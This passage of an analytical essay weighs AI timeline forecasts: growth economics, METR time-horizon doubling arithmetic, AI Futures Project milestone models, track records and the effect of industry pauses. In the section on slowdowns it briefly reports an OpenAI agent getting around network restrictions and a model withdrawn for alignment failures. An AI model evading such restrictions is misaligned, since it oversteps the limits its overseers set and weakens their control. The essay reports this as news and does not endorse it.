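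This is usually an argument against explosive growth, but the same formula also shows how growth could speed up late. If AI took over another five percentage points of today's work each year, output would double in the first ten years, double again in the next five and again in the two and a half after that. Output would follow a hyperbolic curve, becoming infinite after twenty years, even though automation advanced at a constant pace. Nordhaus makes a similar point with pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles the labour productivity of a flight, but going from one to none raises it without limit. Weak growth while AI does only a small part of the work is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

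However, full automation may remain out of reach. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that a superintelligent machine would win the race because it could also automate the work of automating new tasks, but he is assuming the kind of machine whose arrival is in dispute.

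The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see adoption as the main limit. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. They use electricity as their model, because factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory around electric power, which took decades. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes how the journalist Ezra Klein contrasted this essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a singularity is close.

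People who expect rapid change accept that electricity took decades, but deny that AI has to. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says they believe superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after it arrived, perhaps bringing a century of technological progress in ten years. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system could plan its own introduction, or run a new company that has no old habits to change. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such debates are more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. That is largely true of this one, because the two sides can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether electricity is the right comparison.

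The delay between invention and adoption is a reasonable explanation for the missing growth, since even the best AI models of 2025 have had little time to change how companies work. But this explanation is not evidence that the growth will come. If the share of American firms using AI in the Census series kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half in about 2031, which is quick but not unheard of for a new technology. If AI can speed up its own adoption, the share should start rising faster well before then.

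## From curves to dates

To turn a growth curve into a date, a forecaster needs a current value, a growth rate and a threshold. METR's time horizon data provide the first two. The forecaster has to get the threshold elsewhere, because the data don't show how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a programmer or take over research.

### Counting doublings

Claude Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose it was exactly 16 hours, and count a month of full-time work as 167 hours and 125 years of it as 250,000 hours. The horizon then has to double this many times:

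one work-month: log2(167 / 16) = 3.4

125 work-years: log2(250,000 / 16) = 13.9

At one doubling every four months, reaching the work-month takes 13.5 months and reaching the 125 years takes 55.7 months. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches one work-month | Horizon reaches 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, 50% success | May 2027 | November 2030 |
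| Doubling every 89 days | February 2027 | August 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months | March 2028 | May 2034 |
| 80% success | January 2028 | July 2031 |
| 98% success | April 2029 | October 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | April 2027 | September 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | October 2028 |

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, which is close to the 37 hours that the four-month rate implies for its September release. However, the starting value for that calculation was only a lower bound.

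The doubling time matters most for distant thresholds. The fastest and slowest of the three rates give dates 14 months apart for one work-month and almost five years apart for 125 work-years. An error in the starting value matters less. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8 hours, every date with a constant doubling time moves back by one doubling time.

The threshold is mostly a guess. The 125-year figure is one estimate of the horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used three years at 80% success until early 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months, and going from 125 years to one year brings it forward by more than two years.

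A higher required success rate also delays the date. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so the 80% dates come two doublings later. In METR's logistic formula, that ratio implies a 98% horizon of only about 20 minutes, which adds 5.6 doublings. (This assumes that the curve keeps the same slope as models improve.)

The delay is longer still if success means completing a randomly chosen task rather than a typically difficult one. In the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the straight-line path reaches one month at 80% success in February 2029 for a typical task and in October 2030 for a random one. Those dates are later than the table's partly because the data ended before Mythos Preview. The reanalysis may also measure the month in calendar hours, which would add two doublings.

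Work inside companies gives a lower starting point. Naam uses data released by the companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to one work-month takes 9.3 doublings, and at four months per doubling that would happen in November 2029. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly than that, as Naam argues, adding a fixed delay cannot correct for the gap.

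A shrinking doubling time moves distant dates much more than near ones. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one work-month about six weeks earlier than it would with a steady four-month doubling time, and it reaches the 125-year mark 25 months earlier. It becomes infinite in August 2029, before the steady path reaches 125 years. The existing data cannot rule out a shrinkage of that size, so much of the disagreement about distant dates comes from assumptions that no one can yet check.

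### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project simulates the feedback loop instead of extending a single curve. In its model, better AI takes over a growing share of coding and research, so effective compute grows faster and produces still better AI. The forecasters run the model with many combinations of parameter values to get a range of dates for each milestone, then adjust the range by judgement.

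This section uses three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

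The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to build an Automated Coder. The group originally based this estimate on time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore adds two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

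For uplift, they assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all.) Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound, based on METR's second trial with programmers, and that value moves the date to spring 2030. The uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April moves it to September 2027. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive, which would give March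 2027 in the same formula. But programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so dates based on self-reported uplift deserve little confidence.

The leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the revenue method extends this relationship to the revenue the forecasters expect a company with an Automated Coder to have. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

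The forecasters adjust the model's output. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. He did the same with the group's previous model, choosing 2030 for a similar coding milestone when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### The November revision

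In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. With the 1.9-fold figure from Anthropic's index, AI's share works out at

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

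Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would cause a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a SAR in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

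They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing promising ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gave late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because growth from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold between May and November was slower than in most of the simulations.

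The filtered result is the least convincing. If fewer than one in 25 simulations came close to what happened, those that did may have matched by luck while the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure and reached no strong conclusion. One obvious possible cause is the group's assumption, made a year earlier in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That assumption was largely why the 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had.

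The revision also depends heavily on METR's report, which gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which would hardly have changed the forecasts. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's decision to withhold most of the evidence, saying the details could help others go faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and compute for experiments, could still have contributed.

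Others who take the report seriously give less extreme dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

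### What the other forecasts are about

Most public forecasts use the term "AGI" or something like it, but they define it very differently.

| Source and date of forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR, if nobody slows down | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody slows down | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
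| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
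| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of AI. For the weaker kind, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger kind must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car by following instructions. The four-year gap between the dates may therefore reflect expectations about robots as much as expectations about intelligence.

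The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that happening, so it corresponds to a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, not 50%.

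In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 50% date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions influenced many answers more than any underlying model of progress did. The survey also took place before the first reasoning models.

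Definitions explain only part of the spread. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI both cover mental work across almost every field, yet the AI Futures Project gives about the same probability to 2027 as the experts give to the whole period up to 2050. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's report, but Kokotajlo's dates were already much earlier than theirs. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether recent trends will continue and whether AI will speed them up.

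Kurzweil's 2029 date used to be an outlier and is now near the middle of the forecasts with short timelines. His 2045 date is for a billionfold advantage over human brains, which is more extreme than any other event in the table, so agreement on 2029 doesn't support 2045. If AI reached the level of top experts in 2028 and then improved itself quickly, 2045 would be too late, but it could be far too early if progress slowed again soon after AI reached that level.

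Heads of AI companies have moved their dates too. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May he had settled on around 2030, and by October on 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously, which is a reason not to treat his public remarks purely as predictions.

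### Track records

In 2010 Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 147, and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which usually meant a year or two late. His supporters often quote the combined figure of 86%.

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the same set of predictions, which he divided into 172 statements. They found roughly as many false as true. Armstrong considered that good for predictions made ten years ahead, and it probably is, since Kurzweil correctly foresaw a world of portable, wirelessly connected computers. But Kurzweil also expected people to produce most text by dictation. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 from the same book and judged more than half of them clearly wrong.

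We'd expect the worse result for 2019 if Kurzweil was right about the direction of change but too optimistic about its speed, because an error in a growth rate compounds. For example, he predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate at the time for a human brain. According to his own later data, computer price-performance was still about 20 times too low in 2023. His record therefore supports his general expectation of better computers more than it supports his dates.

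The AI Futures Project also grades its own forecasts, but against numbers it published in advance. Its scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described an intelligence explosion in 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this was not the team's central forecast. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later dates, so Alexander suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

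Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared real progress on each measure with the scenario's and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a 50% pace, a change that took six months in the scenario would take twelve in reality. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August the group raised its figure to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded predictions that had failed, including one that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026.

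These grades depend a lot on what the graders count. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the effect at the scenario's start. Three months later, METR's report put the same effect five months ahead of schedule. Naam compares the scenario with real work instead of benchmarks and finds that it overestimated the length of tasks AI can do at 80% success more than 100-fold.

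Experts who expected slow progress have often been wrong about benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 8.6% that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. These errors are a good reason to adjust the panel's near-term benchmark forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about 2050, because AI can do well on a benchmark without outperforming professionals in every occupation.

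Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, and the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, was too early in 2025 and too late in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and no public model passed 8 hours until about six months later. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected in 2026 that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimate was well above that.

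Kokotajlo's dates have swung similarly. His median for AGI was 2027 from 2022 until January 2025, then 2028, and by August 2025 the end of 2029. That November, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed him to the sceptics' side and declared that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, a prediction that remains open until January 2029. A year later Kokotajlo was back at 2027 for a SAR. Forecasters should change their dates when evidence arrives, but a median that can move two or three years in either direction on a few months of data conveys far too much precision on its own.

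### Dates within a lifetime

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates closely matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and defined it as a tendency to predict that favourable technologies will arrive at about the latest date the predictor could still be alive to benefit.

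The evidence for this pattern was anecdotal, and a larger study did not confirm it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy. Many dates fell well before the predictor's expected death and many well after, with no cluster around it. Over a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. Predictions at that range are near enough to interest people but can't be proved wrong soon.

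Kurzweil fits neither version of the law neatly. He was born in 1948, so he turned 70 in 2018 and will be 97 in 2045. He expects medicine to keep him alive until then, so Kelly's wording could still apply. But a rule that allows for the predictor's optimism about medicine can fit almost any date. Even if forecasters have a motive for choosing a date, their forecasts have to be judged on the evidence. The suspicion also hardly applies to forecasts for 2027, because most forecasters of any age can expect to live until then, and many of them fear what they predict.

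### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Kurzweil pointed out that computers kept improving at a steady pace through two world wars and the Great Depression, and took this as evidence that outside events hardly affect the curve. But the people producing the progress might choose to slow it down, and in 2026 two AI companies paused or held back some of their work. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of that month. In September, after one of its agents had got around network restrictions, it announced a pause in training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*.

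So far, these pauses have not visibly changed the trend. Astra's reported time horizon in September was close to what a four-month doubling time implied, and OpenAI had released version 6.2 by late November. One reason is that even a complete two-week stop delays every later date by only two weeks. A permanently slower pace would delay them much more. On the four-month path, the horizon would complete two doublings by early December 2026. If each later doubling took eight months, it would reach one work-month in November rather than May 2027, and 125 work-years in late 2034 rather than late 2030.

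The pauses therefore support Kurzweil's claim that brief interruptions hardly matter, but wars and depressions are a poor guide to the effects of deliberate restraint. Many competing manufacturers made the machines on his chart, and none of them could have stopped the trend alone. Only a few companies can train frontier models today, and they depend on large data centers that governments can find and regulate. If those companies agreed to slow down, the curve could change within months.

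Such an agreement is far from certain. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A company that slows down alone mainly gives its competitors time to catch up. Companies would also need a way to check each other's pace. According to Zvi, OpenAI has proposed tracking how perplexity improves in pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this measure would not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

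Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for such a slowdown. It now forecasts what would happen if AI companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 on that condition, and a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow development enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so a forecaster who expects a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down can still think one is less likely than not that year.

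Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post as their forecast. If companies pause and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met. A fair test will then require measurements of how fast the companies were moving, most of which are still confidential.
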